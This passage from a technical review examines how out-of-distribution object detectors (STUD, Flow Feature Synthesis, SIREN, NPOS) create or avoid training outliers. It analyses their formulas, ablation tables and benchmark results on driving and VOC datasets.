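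PLUM's results also bear on which layer's features VOS should use to fit its Gaussians. Lee, Park and Kang applied the same distance to different layers of the VOC detector and averaged AUROC over the two sets of unknowns. With one ranking for all boxes, the average was 58.5 on the region features that VOS uses and 74.2 on the last backbone stage. With separate rankings by size and border contact, it was 65.0 on the region features and 93.0 on the last backbone stage. The later layers are built to separate the known classes, and they may discard what distinguishes an unknown object from those classes or make it hard to measure. Virtual outliers drawn from backbone features might therefore be more useful, although a detector would need a different uncertainty head to train on them.

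In the same tests, VOS rejects some groups of known boxes much more often than others. With a threshold that accepts 95% of known boxes overall, the BDD100K detector trained with VOS rejects 66.8% of those in its worst group, where boxes are grouped by size and border contact. The worst-group rejection rate is 52.9% for the energy score on a plain detector and 5.8% for PLUM.

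## Unknown objects taken from video frames

VOS generates its outliers, but driving video already contains many objects outside the training classes, such as billboards, traffic cones, overbridges and street lights, which appear without labelled boxes. In *Unknown-Aware Object Detection*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2022) train a detector on such objects using spatial-temporal unknown distillation (STUD). Two of the paper's four authors also developed VOS. "Distillation" is used in its chemical sense of separating one substance from a mixture.

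STUD needs video only for training. At test time the detector scores each box in a single image, as VOS does.

### From a key frame to a distilled unknown

Each training step starts with a key frame, which supplies the known objects. STUD then randomly picks three reference frames from the nine frames before the key frame and the nine after it. The BDD100K tracking videos have labels at five frames a second, according to *Quasi-Dense Similarity Learning for Multiple Object Tracking* (2020). If STUD uses only these labelled frames, nine frames span 1.8 seconds. A car at 50 km/h covers 25 metres in that time, so the reference frames show much the same street with a few new objects.

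The region proposal network proposes boxes around possible objects in each reference frame, and STUD keeps those whose objectness exceeds a threshold. It then computes each proposal's energy from the class logits and keeps the proposals between the 40th and 60th percentiles of energy in each frame. It excludes proposals with low energy because they may be known objects, such as cars, which the detector should not learn to reject. It excludes those with high energy because they may be plain background, which the detector could learn to reject without learning much about other objects.

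A small encoder, made of two convolutional layers and an average pooling step, turns the features $h$ of each object into a vector $\hat h$. STUD uses these vectors to measure the squared distance between known object $i$ in the key frame and candidate $j$ from the reference frames:

$$s_{i,j}=\lVert \hat h_i-\hat h_j\rVert^2$$

It then averages the candidates' original features, with weights that grow exponentially with distance:

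$$\hat o_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,h_j,\qquad \alpha_{i,j}=\frac{e^{s_{i,j}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{i,k}}}$$

The result $\hat o_i$, which sums over candidates from all three reference frames, is the distilled unknown for object $i$. A key frame with five cars and one pedestrian therefore yields six distilled unknowns, each using the same candidates with different weights.

The detector computes the energy of each distilled unknown and trains on it with the same logistic loss as VOS, weighted at 0.05 for BDD100K. The energy has no learned class weights, and the uncertainty head has a single coefficient, so the boundary between known and unknown stays at an energy of zero. VOS adds this loss late in training, but Du and colleagues' algorithm for STUD has no such delay. So early in training, the energies used to select candidates come from a classifier that has learned little.

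### How the weights behave

Suppose three candidates lie at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from a known car. The exponentials of these squared distances are 2.7, 7.4 and 54.6, which add up to 64.7, so the weights are 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84. The distilled unknown therefore consists mostly of the farthest candidate.

This depends on the scale of the distances. If all three were ten times smaller, the weights would be 0.29, 0.32 and 0.39, close to a plain average. Du and colleagues show a real street scene in which seven proposals have weights between 0.07 and 0.22. Their squared distances differ by at most about 1.1, so no single proposal dominates.

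The encoder sets that scale, and it affects the total loss only through the weights. If gradients pass through the weights, training can lower the loss by shifting weight towards candidates that are already easy to distinguish from known objects. The detector would probably learn less from these candidates.

Measuring distance to one known object at a time has another weakness. A car in a reference frame is very unlike a pedestrian in the key frame, so if the car passes the energy filter, it can get a large weight in the pedestrian's distilled unknown. The detector then learns to reject something that is largely a car. The tracking videos also have labelled boxes on the reference frames, so a stricter version could discard every proposal that overlaps one.

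### Whether an average of objects can be an object

An average of a billboard's features and a street light's features probably matches no real object. The encoder's convolutions need a grid of cells as input, so STUD appears to average the pooled arrays that the detector computes before it produces region features. Each cell would be averaged with the cell in the same position, such as the top left of the billboard with the top left of the street light. Even a double exposure of the two objects would not generally produce these features, because the backbone is nonlinear.

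The average can also land among the known objects, because the weights depend on each candidate's distance from the known object and the formula doesn't constrain where the average falls. For example, with a single feature, a car could be at 0 and two candidates at −3 and 3. Both candidates are at a squared distance of 9 from the car, so each gets a weight of one half and their average is 0, the same position as the car.

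Du and colleagues argue that combining several objects captures a more diverse distribution of unknowns than single objects do. Each distilled unknown draws on more objects, but averaging also makes the distilled unknowns more alike. If the candidates were independent and equally spread, averages using the seven weights in the street scene would be spread only 40% as widely as the single objects. Averages using weights of 0.04, 0.11 and 0.84 would be spread 85% as widely.

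These points don't show that the method fails. The virtual outliers of VOS have no object behind them either, and they still improve detection.

### Results on driving video

The main experiments use Faster R-CNN with ResNet-50 and take unknown objects from COCO and from nuImages, a set of driving images. The table leaves out three of the eight earlier methods. Training times are for four graphics cards.

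| Method | Hours | mAP | FPR95, COCO | AUROC, COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 9.1 | 31.0 | 90.11 | 66.32 | 93.98 | 59.21 |
| Energy score | 9.1 | 31.0 | 78.36 | 73.75 | 86.02 | 67.08 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.1 | 31.0 | 63.06 | 79.95 | 79.02 | 68.94 |
| CSI | 15.3 | 29.8 | 69.38 | 80.85 | 80.06 | 72.59 |
| GAN images | 14.6 | 30.1 | 67.95 | 78.33 | 88.53 | 66.50 |
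| STUD | 10.1 | 30.5 ± 0.2 | 52.18 ± 2.2 | 85.67 ± 0.6 | 77.57 ± 3.0 | 75.67 ± 0.7 |

With COCO unknowns, STUD's FPR95 is 10.88 points lower than that of the Mahalanobis distance, the best earlier method. The paper's claim of a reduction of more than 10% comes from this difference. STUD lowers mAP by only half a point and adds only one hour of training.

With nuImages unknowns, STUD's lead in FPR95 is only 1.45 points, about half of its standard deviation over three runs. Its lead in AUROC is clearer, at 3.1 points over CSI. But STUD still accepts more than three quarters of the unknown objects in nuImages as known, and COCO's different settings may explain part of the large gap between results on the two sets of unknowns.

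STUD's advantage on COCO nearly disappears with a stronger backbone, RegNetX-4.0GF. Its FPR95 is 52.51, against 52.98 for CSI and 54.02 for the Mahalanobis distance. The new backbone does not improve STUD's FPR95, but it improves that of the energy score on a plain detector from 78.36 to 64.79. On nuImages with the same backbone, a score based on correlations between features, called Gram matrices, has a much better FPR95 than STUD (63.61 against 79.75) but a much worse AUROC (67.47 against 76.55).

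Du and colleagues also trained on Youtube-VIS, a collection of everyday videos with 40 labelled classes, more than half of them animals. STUD's FPR95 was 79.82 with COCO unknowns and 76.93 with nuImages, compared with 80.21 and 84.85 for CSI. In *Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection*, Kumar, Šegvić and colleagues (2023) list STUD at 83.93 for Youtube-VIS with COCO unknowns and the same ResNet-50 backbone, apparently from their own training run. That is about four points worse than Du and colleagues' figure and would put STUD behind CSI.

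### Two different tests on BDD100K

The main STUD table has no row for VOS, although the paper builds on the VOS loss. Results from the VOS paper cannot be compared directly with STUD's because, although both papers train on BDD100K and test on COCO, they use different parts of BDD100K. The VOS paper reports an FPR95 of 44.27 and the STUD paper reports 52.18, where lower is better.

| | VOS | STUD |
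|---|---|---|
| Known classes | 10 | 8, without traffic lights and signs |
| Training images | 69,853 | 273,406 |
| Test images with known objects | 10,000 | 39,973 |
| COCO images with unknowns | 1,880 | 1,914 |
| Training iterations | 90,000 | 52,500 |
| FPR95 of the energy score, COCO | 60.06 | 78.36 |
| FPR95 of CSI, COCO | 47.10 | 69.38 |

The setup affects the scores considerably. In the last two rows, CSI on a ResNet-50 detector scores 22 points worse in the STUD paper than in the VOS paper, a larger difference than any lead either paper reports over its best competitor.

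One likely reason is the variety of the training scenes. For image tasks, Yu and colleagues labelled one frame from each video, taken at the tenth second, so the VOS images come from about 70,000 videos. STUD's training set is very close in size to the tracking set, which has 278,000 frames from only 1,400 videos. STUD's detector is trained on four times as many images, but they come from far fewer scenes.

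Compared with the energy score on a plain detector, STUD lowers FPR95 on COCO by 26 points and VOS lowers it by 16. These reductions are still hard to compare, because STUD starts from a much worse detector and has more room to improve. A fair comparison would train VOS on the same video frames as STUD.

### Simpler sources of outliers

Du and colleagues replaced the distilled unknowns with simpler outliers, using BDD100K video and ResNet-50 throughout.

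| Source of outliers | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, nuImages | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled unknowns (STUD) | 85.67 | 75.67 | 30.5 |
| Known objects plus Gaussian noise | 83.64 | 71.50 | 30.3 |
| One object with middling energy | 83.60 | 71.24 | 30.3 |
| The farthest object | 83.04 | 71.38 | 30.2 |
| Blends of known objects | 81.76 | 70.17 | 27.6 |
| Background proposals | 80.94 | 72.92 | 30.0 |
| A random object | 79.61 | 70.42 | 30.3 |
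| Images from a GAN | 78.33 | 66.50 | 30.1 |

A single real object from the video, chosen for its moderate energy, works no better than a known object with noise added. This casts some doubt on the idea behind STUD, since the noise contains no information about billboards or street lights. The full method beats both by about 2 points on COCO and 4 on nuImages, so the benefit seems to come more from how STUD combines the objects than from their being real.

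Such comparisons also carry over poorly between datasets. Noise outliers do almost 10 points better here than a plain detector with the energy score, but they did much worse than that baseline in the VOS experiments on VOC.

When STUD uses one reference frame instead of three, AUROC on COCO falls by 5.24 points, to 80.43. That is lower than the 83.60 from a single object without averaging, so averaging within one frame seems to hurt, and the gain appears only when STUD combines frames. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to a greater variety of objects, but this is not fully convincing, because frames less than two seconds from the key frame mostly show the same objects. Performance also falls with more than three frames, which they attribute to redundant features.

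The range from which STUD draws frames has a similar effect. Drawing them from the whole video instead of within nine frames lowers AUROC on COCO from 85.67 to 80.35. According to Du and colleagues, distant frames show different scenes, whose objects are too easy to distinguish from the known ones.

### Are the background patches too easy?

Kumar and colleagues object that the background patches STUD extracts may lie far from the boundary between known and unknown objects, in which case training on them would do little to help the detector learn that boundary. Their flow-based method reaches a slightly lower FPR95 than STUD on BDD100K video with unknown objects from nuImages, but the two methods differ in too many ways for this comparison to test the objection.

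The filtering ablation is more directly relevant. In it, Du and colleagues trained STUD on different fifths of the energy ranking. The table is based on the assumption that the ranking runs from low energy to high, as the formula suggests.

| Proposals kept | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (no filter) | 62.23 | 83.54 | 82.87 | 72.29 |
| 0–20% (most like known objects) | 61.41 | 82.33 | 83.66 | 74.86 |
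| 20–40% | 57.73 | 82.13 | 85.43 | 74.09 |
| 40–60% (STUD) | 52.18 | 77.57 | 85.67 | 75.67 |
| 60–80% | 62.29 | 85.12 | 83.47 | 73.44 |
| 80–100% (least like known objects) | 65.86 | 88.47 | 82.46 | 72.50 |

The highest fifth gives the worst FPR95 on both sets of unknowns, so Kumar and colleagues are probably right that distant patches make poor outliers. But STUD already discards the most distant ones, which lowers FPR95 on COCO by 10 points compared with no filter.

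The filter does not fully resolve the objection. It ranks proposals within each frame, so it keeps the middle fifth whatever their energies are. In a frame of mostly empty road, the middle fifth may be plain background, and in dense traffic it may be cars. The candidates farthest from the known object then get the largest weights, which partly counteracts a filter meant to remove the easy ones. Du and colleagues plot the energies of known objects and distilled unknowns after training, and the two separate well. This shows that the detector learned to tell them apart, but not whether they were close before training.

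Two papers give conflicting explanations for why background proposals make poor outliers. In the VOS paper, Du says they are too close to the known objects. In the STUD paper, Du and colleagues say that background proposals and random objects are too simple to shape the boundary. Each explanation could hold for a different dataset, since a background proposal may be half a car or a patch of sky, but neither paper measures how far the proposals are from the known objects.

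Even with a perfect energy ranking, the filter removes the unknown objects on which the detector most needs correcting, the ones it confidently mistakes for known objects. A deer labelled "pedestrian", for example, has low energy, so the filter removes it along with the real pedestrians.

### How sensitive the results are to the settings

STUD's result depends on the weight of the uncertainty loss as well. Du and colleagues tested five values:

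| Loss weight | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, nuImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, nuImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 63.52 | 86.18 | 83.49 | 70.70 |
| 0.04 | 59.52 | 84.01 | 84.03 | 72.09 |
| 0.05 | 52.18 | 77.57 | 85.67 | 75.67 |
| 0.06 | 57.37 | 85.53 | 84.59 | 72.60 |
| 0.07 | 55.03 | 84.43 | 84.18 | 71.21 |

Changing the weight by 0.01 in either direction raises FPR95 by 5 to 8 points. With nuImages unknowns, every alternative in this table and the filtering table has a higher FPR95 than the plain Mahalanobis distance.

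The ablations use the same COCO and nuImages unknowns as the main results, and the chosen value is the best one in both tables. Du and colleagues tuned VOS on noisy images instead, but the STUD paper doesn't describe using a separate set for tuning. If the settings were chosen using the test unknowns, the main results are somewhat too favourable. STUD would probably keep its advantage on COCO, where most of the alternatives still beat the Mahalanobis distance, but it might lose its small lead in FPR95 on nuImages.

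The form of the loss matters even more. Replacing the logistic loss with the squared hinge loss raises FPR95 on COCO to 74.73, and training the detector with an extra class for unknowns raises it to 84.34, with an AUROC of only 59.40.

### Outliers in later work

Few later methods seem to take their training outliers from neighbouring video frames. Kumar and colleagues train on the same videos but generate their outliers from a learned density. *Detecting the unknown in Object Detection* (2022) uses unlabelled objects in the training images. When the region proposal network gives a background region a high objectness score, the method labels that region "unknown" and trains an extra class on it. The method keeps STUD's main idea, that the training data already contain unknown objects, but doesn't need video or averages.

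Other methods for driving get their outliers from sources other than video frames. *UNCOVER* (2024) trains on mosaics of four pictures, two of which come from a separate collection such as COCO. It trains on eight BDD100K classes and uses traffic lights and signs as unknowns in its tests. Those objects would be a poor test for STUD because they appear so often in its training video. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) uses synthetic outliers.

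For lidar data, *HD-OOD3D* (2024) compares two ways to create unknowns when only known objects have labels. Automatically labelling the top-ranked candidates, which are real unlabelled objects, was more promising than resizing known objects. STUD's ablation found no such difference between real objects and noise.

Researchers have used video more for testing. *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval* (Maag, Chan and colleagues, 2022) provides 20 real street sequences and 26 synthetic ones for testing how well a system finds unknown objects and follows them from frame to frame. The paper also uses tracking to retrieve sequences with unknown objects from unlabelled street video. Such sequences could supply training outliers that each show one real object from several distances and angles, without averaging it with others.

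## Outliers from learned feature densities and reshaped features

Du and colleagues select each virtual outlier using only the Gaussian of its own class. An outlier for "sheep" could therefore look like an ordinary "cow", and training on it would teach the detector to reject cows. Kumar and colleagues raise this objection and address it by using a single density model for all classes. Other researchers change the features so that known classes are easier to model or separate from unknown objects.

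### How often an outlier of one class fits another class better

The Gaussian model gives the size of the problem. As before, write a draw from class $A$ as $v=\hat\mu_A+\hat\Sigma^{1/2}z$, where $z$ consists of independent standard normal numbers. Let $\delta=\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(\hat\mu_B-\hat\mu_A)$. The length of $\delta$, written $d$, is the Mahalanobis distance between the two class means. The squared distance from $v$ to the mean of $A$ is $\lVert z\rVert^2$, and to the mean of $B$ it is $\lVert z-\delta\rVert^2$. Because the classes share a covariance, $v$ is likelier under $B$ exactly when it lies closer to the mean of $B$:

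$$\lVert z-\delta\rVert^2<\lVert z\rVert^2\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{z^\top\delta}{d}>\frac d2$$

$z^\top\delta/d$ has a standard normal distribution, so the probability is $\Phi(-d/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is 16% at $d=2$ and 2% at $d=4$. This probability is also the error rate of the best possible classifier for two equally common classes, so the problem is greatest for classes that the detector already confuses.

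The probability is slightly higher for a virtual outlier, which lies only 8% farther out than a typical draw. But the chances add up across many classes. The last column of the table assumes 20 classes, as in VOC, with all pairs of means equally far apart.

| Distance between means | Ordinary draw likelier under one given other class | Virtual outlier likelier under one given other class | Virtual outlier likelier under any of 19 others |
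|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 18% | 68% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 25% |
| 6 | 0.13% | 0.28% | 3.5% |

Even so, an outlier that is more likely under $B$ than under $A$ is very unlikely under $B$. It lies 34.7 from the mean of $A$. If the means are 4 apart and the outlier's offset from the mean of $A$ has a component of 2.5 standard deviations towards the mean of $B$, it lies 34.6 from the mean of $B$, farther than 99.9% of draws from $B$. To lie at the typical distance of 32 for draws from $B$, it would need a component of more than 13 standard deviations, however far apart the means are. A "sheep" outlier that looks like an ordinary cow therefore practically never occurs under the Gaussian model.

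The objection is stronger if real features don't fit the Gaussian model well. Kumar and colleagues plot log-likelihoods under the class Gaussians for known VOC objects, background patches and virtual outliers. The three groups overlap far more than under the density model Kumar and colleagues propose. They take this as evidence of the cross-class problem, but a poor Gaussian fit within each class would produce the same overlap.

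### VOS with a cross-class check

Kumar and colleagues also tested the objection directly. Their variant, VOS+, discards any outlier whose likelihood is higher under another class than under its own. The table compares VOS+ with VOS and their own method, Flow Feature Synthesis, on VOC with the RegNetX backbone.

| Method | FPR95, COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | Training hours |
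|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.22 | 52.74 | 89.04 | 85.97 | 2.43 |
| VOS+ | 45.59 | 47.96 | 89.40 | 87.19 | 7.38 |
| Flow Feature Synthesis | 44.15 | 45.08 | 89.71 | 88.29 | 2.18 |

The check lowers FPR95 by 2.6 points on COCO and 4.8 on OpenImages, but it triples the training time. The gain on OpenImages is doubtful, because the VOS figure in this comparison is unusually high. Du and colleagues reported 48.33 for VOS with the same backbone, averaged over three runs, which is almost the same as VOS+'s 47.96. On COCO they reported 47.77 with a standard deviation of 1.1, so VOS+ is still better by about two standard deviations.

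Kumar and colleagues attribute the extra time to computing likelihoods under each class in turn. Much of this time looks avoidable, because with a shared covariance, comparing two classes takes only one dot product per outlier, and only the few draws that VOS would keep need the check.

### One normalizing flow for all classes

Flow Feature Synthesis replaces the class Gaussians with a normalizing flow, an invertible network $f$ that turns a region feature $l$ into a vector $z$ of the same length. Training adjusts the network until the vectors $z$ from known objects follow a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any feature:

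$$p(l)=p_Z\big(f(l)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial l}\right|$$

The first factor is the Gaussian density at $z=f(l)$, and the second measures how much $f$ expands or compresses space around $l$. For example, if a feature has one coordinate and $f(l)=(l-3)/2$, then $l=5$ maps to $z=1$, where the standard Gaussian has density 0.242. The map halves all lengths, so the density of the feature is half that, 0.121, which matches the density at 5 of a Gaussian with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A trained flow stretches space by different amounts in different places, so it can also represent several clusters or lopsided ones.

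Kumar and colleagues use Glow, a flow built from coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves half of the coordinates unchanged and scales and shifts the other half by amounts that a small network computes from the unchanged half. The layer can be reversed by recomputing those amounts and undoing the scaling and shift. The determinant is also easy to compute because it depends only on the scaling factors. Two coupling layers gave the best results, and adding more worsened detection of unknowns, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to overfitting or harder optimisation.

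The flow trains together with the detector by minimising $-\log p(l)$ on known objects. After a set number of iterations, the outliers come in as follows:

1. Draw random vectors from the standard Gaussian and run the flow backwards to turn them into synthetic features.
2. Compute the exact likelihood of each synthetic feature and keep the least likely one.
3. Compute its energy and train the detector with the same kind of logistic loss as in VOS.

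Kumar and colleagues generated 200 features when testing how many outliers to keep, whereas VOS draws 200,000 per step on VOC. Keeping more than one outlier made results worse, as it did for VOS. Generating more features improved detection up to a point and then harmed it, which they think happened because the least likely feature was too far from the known objects. At test time the detector uses only the energy score, so it does not need the flow.

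A joint density largely removes the cross-class problem. If class $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the objects, then

$$p(l)=\sum_k \pi_k\,p_k(l)\quad\text{so}\quad p_k(l)\le\frac{p(l)}{\pi_k}$$

The joint density is the sum of the class densities weighted by class frequency, so a feature that is unlikely under it is unlikely under every class. For a class with 1% of the objects, the class density can be up to 100 times the joint density, which is a small factor when densities differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. The guarantee holds only as far as the flow fits the features, and the flow has few examples of rare classes to learn from. VOS could obtain the same guarantee by ranking its samples by their density under the weighted sum of its Gaussians.

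Unlike in VOS, the uncertainty loss also trains the flow that generates the outliers. It pushes the flow towards features that the detector can already tell apart from known objects, while the likelihood loss pulls the flow back towards the known data. Kumar and colleagues expect the two losses to balance at the edge of the known data. If the uncertainty loss dominates, the flow could produce outliers so easy to recognize that the detector learns little from them.

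### Why the type of flow may matter

Kumar and colleagues compared four flows on VOC with COCO unknowns. In two of them, the determinant is the same for every feature.

| Flow | Determinant | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE | constant | 48.23 | 88.46 |
| GIN | constant | 48.31 | 88.36 |
| RealNVP | varies | 45.76 | 88.95 |
| Glow | varies | 44.15 | 89.71 |

If the determinant is constant, the least likely feature is the one with the longest Gaussian vector $z$. In 1,024 dimensions, the longest of 200 such vectors is only about 6% longer than a typical one, so selecting the least likely feature has little effect, as with VOS. Consistent with this, NICE and GIN have almost the same FPR95 as VOS in the same experiments (48.22).

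RealNVP and Glow can also assign a low likelihood to a feature of ordinary length in $z$ if the flow spreads its density thinly around that feature. This is likely in the gaps between classes, because a smooth invertible map cannot fully split one Gaussian into separate clusters. VOS rarely places outliers in these gaps. The pattern fits this explanation, but it is based on one reported figure per flow.

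### Moving samples to the boundary

Kumar and colleagues also tried to place outliers at a chosen likelihood. They start from synthetic features $o$ and repeatedly move them in the direction in which the likelihood falls fastest:

$$o\leftarrow o-\tau\,\frac{\partial \log p(o)}{\partial o}$$

The step size is $\tau$. The process stops when the average log-likelihood of the outliers falls to that of the least likely known object. The update as written is ordinary gradient descent with no random term, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that adds random noise at every step.

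The best version used four outliers and reached an FPR95 of 47.23 on COCO, worse than the 44.15 from keeping the least likely sample. With 16 outliers, FPR95 rose to about 59. Kumar and colleagues suggest that points at the boundary do not represent the space beyond it well enough. They also note that only the average has to reach the threshold, so some outliers may stay among known objects while others move far away. The threshold depends on a single known object, which could be mislabelled or mostly hidden.

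### Results of Flow Feature Synthesis

The table sets the flow's results beside those of VOS and STUD. BDD100K here means the video set from the STUD experiments.

| Known objects | Unknown objects | Backbone | Earlier method | FPR95, earlier | FPR95, flow | AUROC, earlier | AUROC, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | COCO | RegNetX | VOS | 47.77 | 44.15 | 89.00 | 89.71 |
| VOC | OpenImages | RegNetX | VOS | 48.33 | 45.08 | 87.59 | 88.29 |
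| VOC | COCO | ResNet-50 | VOS | 49.67 | 43.12 | 88.43 | 89.84 |
| BDD100K | nuImages | RegNetX | STUD | 79.75 | 76.68 | 76.55 | 77.53 |
| Youtube-VIS | COCO | RegNetX | STUD | 81.14 | 83.06 | 74.82 | 76.37 |
| Youtube-VIS | COCO | ResNet-50 | STUD | 83.93 | 81.90 | 74.54 | 76.35 |

Kumar and colleagues describe the first result as a 7.58% decrease in FPR95, which is a relative decrease equal to 3.6 percentage points. Their 3.85% decrease on BDD100K is also relative and equals 3.1 points. The gains on VOC are two to three times the standard deviation that Du and colleagues measured for VOS with RegNetX, so the flow probably improves on VOS there, though modestly.

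The advantage on BDD100K is less certain. STUD did better with the older ResNet-50 backbone, where Du and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 77.57 with a standard deviation of 3.0. The flow's 76.68 is less than a point lower. The two detectors also seem to differ in more than their outliers. The flow's detector has an mAP of 36.2, against 32.3 for STUD, and it trained in 2.7 hours, against 11 on the same hardware. STUD's video step adds only about a tenth to the training time, which is too little to explain that difference.

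Changing the loss has a larger effect than replacing the Gaussians with a flow. When Kumar and colleagues kept the flow's outliers but replaced the logistic loss with a hinge loss, FPR95 on COCO rose from 44.15 to 51.32, which is higher than with VOS.

For lidar detectors, Piroli and colleagues learn the features with an autoencoder and add noise to its compressed vectors. Their method has an FPR95 of 26.47 on KITTI, compared with 28.35 for VOS.

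### SIREN: training features to cluster on a sphere

*SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) uses no synthetic outliers. It trains the detector to produce features that follow a simple distribution chosen in advance. This changes the detector's training, whereas SAFE, by Wilson and colleagues, keeps the detector frozen.

A two-layer network shortens each object's feature to a vector $r$ with 16 coordinates for VOC or 64 for BDD100K, and rescales it to length 1. Every object thus becomes a point on a sphere, and only its direction matters. SIREN models each class with a von Mises-Fisher distribution:

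$$p(r)=Z_d(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu^\top r}$$

Here, $d$ is the number of coordinates, $\mu$ is the mean direction of the class, $\mu^\top r$ is the cosine of the angle between $r$ and $\mu$, and $Z_d(\kappa)$ makes the total probability 1. The concentration $\kappa$ determines how tightly the class clusters. At $\kappa=10$, the density along the mean direction is about 150 times the density at an angle of 60 degrees and about 22,000 times the density at a right angle.

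A Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction and a mean of length 1 becomes a von Mises-Fisher distribution with $\kappa=1/\sigma^2$ when restricted to vectors of length 1. The single number $\kappa$ describes the spread of each class, so there is no covariance matrix to estimate. The 20 VOC classes need 340 numbers in total, compared with 524,800 covariance entries in VOS.

SIREN adds this loss for an object of class $y$:

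$$-\log\frac{Z_d(\kappa_y)\,e^{\kappa_y\mu_y^\top r}}{\sum_j Z_d(\kappa_j)\,e^{\kappa_j\mu_j^\top r}}$$

This loss has the form of a softmax loss and pulls each object towards the mean direction of its own class and away from those of the other classes. The mean directions are running averages in which each new object has a weight of 5%. The detector learns a separate $\kappa$ for each class, starting from 10. In 16 dimensions, a $\kappa$ of 10 gives a loose cluster whose members typically lie about 60 degrees from the mean direction.

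The score at test time is either the object's highest density under any class or its distance to the tenth-nearest training vector.

The main tests use Deformable DETR. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95.

| Method | VOC, COCO | VOC, OpenImages | BDD100K, COCO | BDD100K, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 50.28 / 97.39 | 49.08 / 97.88 | 76.83 / 70.86 | 77.98 / 71.43 |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.15 / 91.80 | 59.64 / 91.36 | 80.90 / 64.75 | 79.64 / 61.13 |
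| VOS | 54.40 / 97.46 | 52.77 / 97.07 | 77.33 / 76.44 | 76.62 / 72.58 |
| Dismax | 75.21 / 82.05 | 70.66 / 76.37 | 72.14 / 77.62 | 67.18 / 81.23 |
| SIREN, class density | 76.10 / 75.49 | 71.05 / 78.36 | 80.06 / 67.54 | 79.77 / 66.31 |
| SIREN, nearest neighbours | 78.23 / 64.77 | 74.93 / 65.99 | 86.56 / 53.97 | 89.00 / 47.28 |

VOS is close to chance on VOC with Deformable DETR, although it reached an AUROC of 88.70 with COCO unknowns on Faster R-CNN. Deformable DETR gives each class its own yes-or-no probability rather than using a softmax. Its features also form irregular shapes that a Gaussian fits badly, according to the SIREN paper. Either difference could explain why VOS fails on this detector.

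The benefit of reshaping the features is clearest when the scoring method is held fixed. When nearest neighbours provide the score, SIREN's training raises AUROC from 62.15 to 78.23 on VOC with COCO unknowns. It does not harm ordinary detection, since mAP is 60.8 against 60.6 for the plain detector. The paper's headline gain of 22.53 points of AUROC is relative to OW-DETR, a detector for unknown objects that scores 55.70 in this test. The gain over Dismax, the strongest earlier method on VOC, is 3 points with COCO unknowns and 4.3 with OpenImages.

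FPR95 is more than 10 points lower with the nearest-neighbour score than with the class-density score in all four columns. So even features trained to follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution do not fit it closely enough for its density to be the better score.

Deformable DETR with SIREN is also no better than Faster R-CNN with VOS at recognising unknowns. On BDD100K, its AUROC is about the same, but its FPR95 is about 10 points higher. On VOC it is worse on both measures, even though Deformable DETR is much better at detecting known objects. Du and colleagues report that SIREN is also competitive on convolutional detectors.

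Some image classifiers still use von Mises-Fisher features. *MARVEL* (2026) applies them to data in which some classes are rare. In such data, a feature vector's length often reflects how common its class is, and rescaling every vector to length 1 removes this bias. BDD100K has a similar imbalance between cars and trains, though *MARVEL* concerns classification, not detection.

### Sampling around boundary points

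*Non-parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS) also uses synthetic outliers, but without assuming a particular distribution for the features of the known classes. It rescales the training features to length 1 and measures the distance from each one to its $k$-th nearest neighbour. The features with the largest distances lie in sparse regions, so NPOS treats them as boundary points. It draws several candidates from a narrow Gaussian centred on each boundary point and keeps the candidate whose $k$-th nearest training feature is farthest away.

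NPOS again uses a logistic loss, but its network for separating known features from outliers takes the whole feature vector instead of its energy. The network can therefore use differences between features that leave the logits unchanged. At test time, NPOS drops this network and uses the largest softmax probability, computed from the cosines between the feature and each class's reference vector.

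The filter only compares candidates with one another, so NPOS still keeps one even if all the candidates around a point fall among known objects. *OVOR* (2024), which uses virtual outliers to train classifiers that learn new classes over time, notes that NPOS can produce outliers within the training data.

All of the NPOS experiments use image classifiers. Some of them also vary the classification loss, which helps to separate its effect from that of the Gaussian assumption. NPOS normally uses a loss that gathers each class around its reference vector. On 100 ImageNet classes, with a fine-tuned CLIP model, the average FPR95 was as follows:

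| Source of outliers | Ordinary cross-entropy | Loss that gathers each class |
|---|---|---|
| Class Gaussians (VOS) | 19.16 | 15.08 |
| Boundary points (NPOS) | 17.94 | 5.76 |

With ordinary cross-entropy, switching from Gaussians to boundary points improves FPR95 by only 1.2 points. With the other loss, it improves FPR95 by 9.3 points. Most of the advantage of NPOS therefore appears only when training also reshapes the features. (The paper calls the Gaussian version with the second loss VOS+, but it has no cross-class check and is unrelated to the VOS+ of Kumar and colleagues.)

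If NPOS were used in a detector, many of the boundary points would probably be small or cropped objects from known classes, which lay far from their class means in the tests by Lee, Park and Kang. Outliers sampled around these points could teach the detector to reject distant pedestrians or cars at the edge of the image.

### Later ways of placing outliers

Du describes Dream-OOD, which turns NPOS-style outliers into images. It trains a classifier's features to match the text embeddings that an image generator uses for class names, draws outliers around boundary points in that space, and feeds them to the generator. For 100 ImageNet classes, it produces 100,000 images.

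Li and Zhang's method, HamOS, places outliers between classes using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard method for drawing varied samples from a distribution. It starts with the midpoint between two neighbouring classes on the sphere, gives that point a random push, and lets it move like a ball over a landscape that slopes down away from both classes. The positions after successive pushes become the outliers, so one path supplies points both close to the known classes and farther away.

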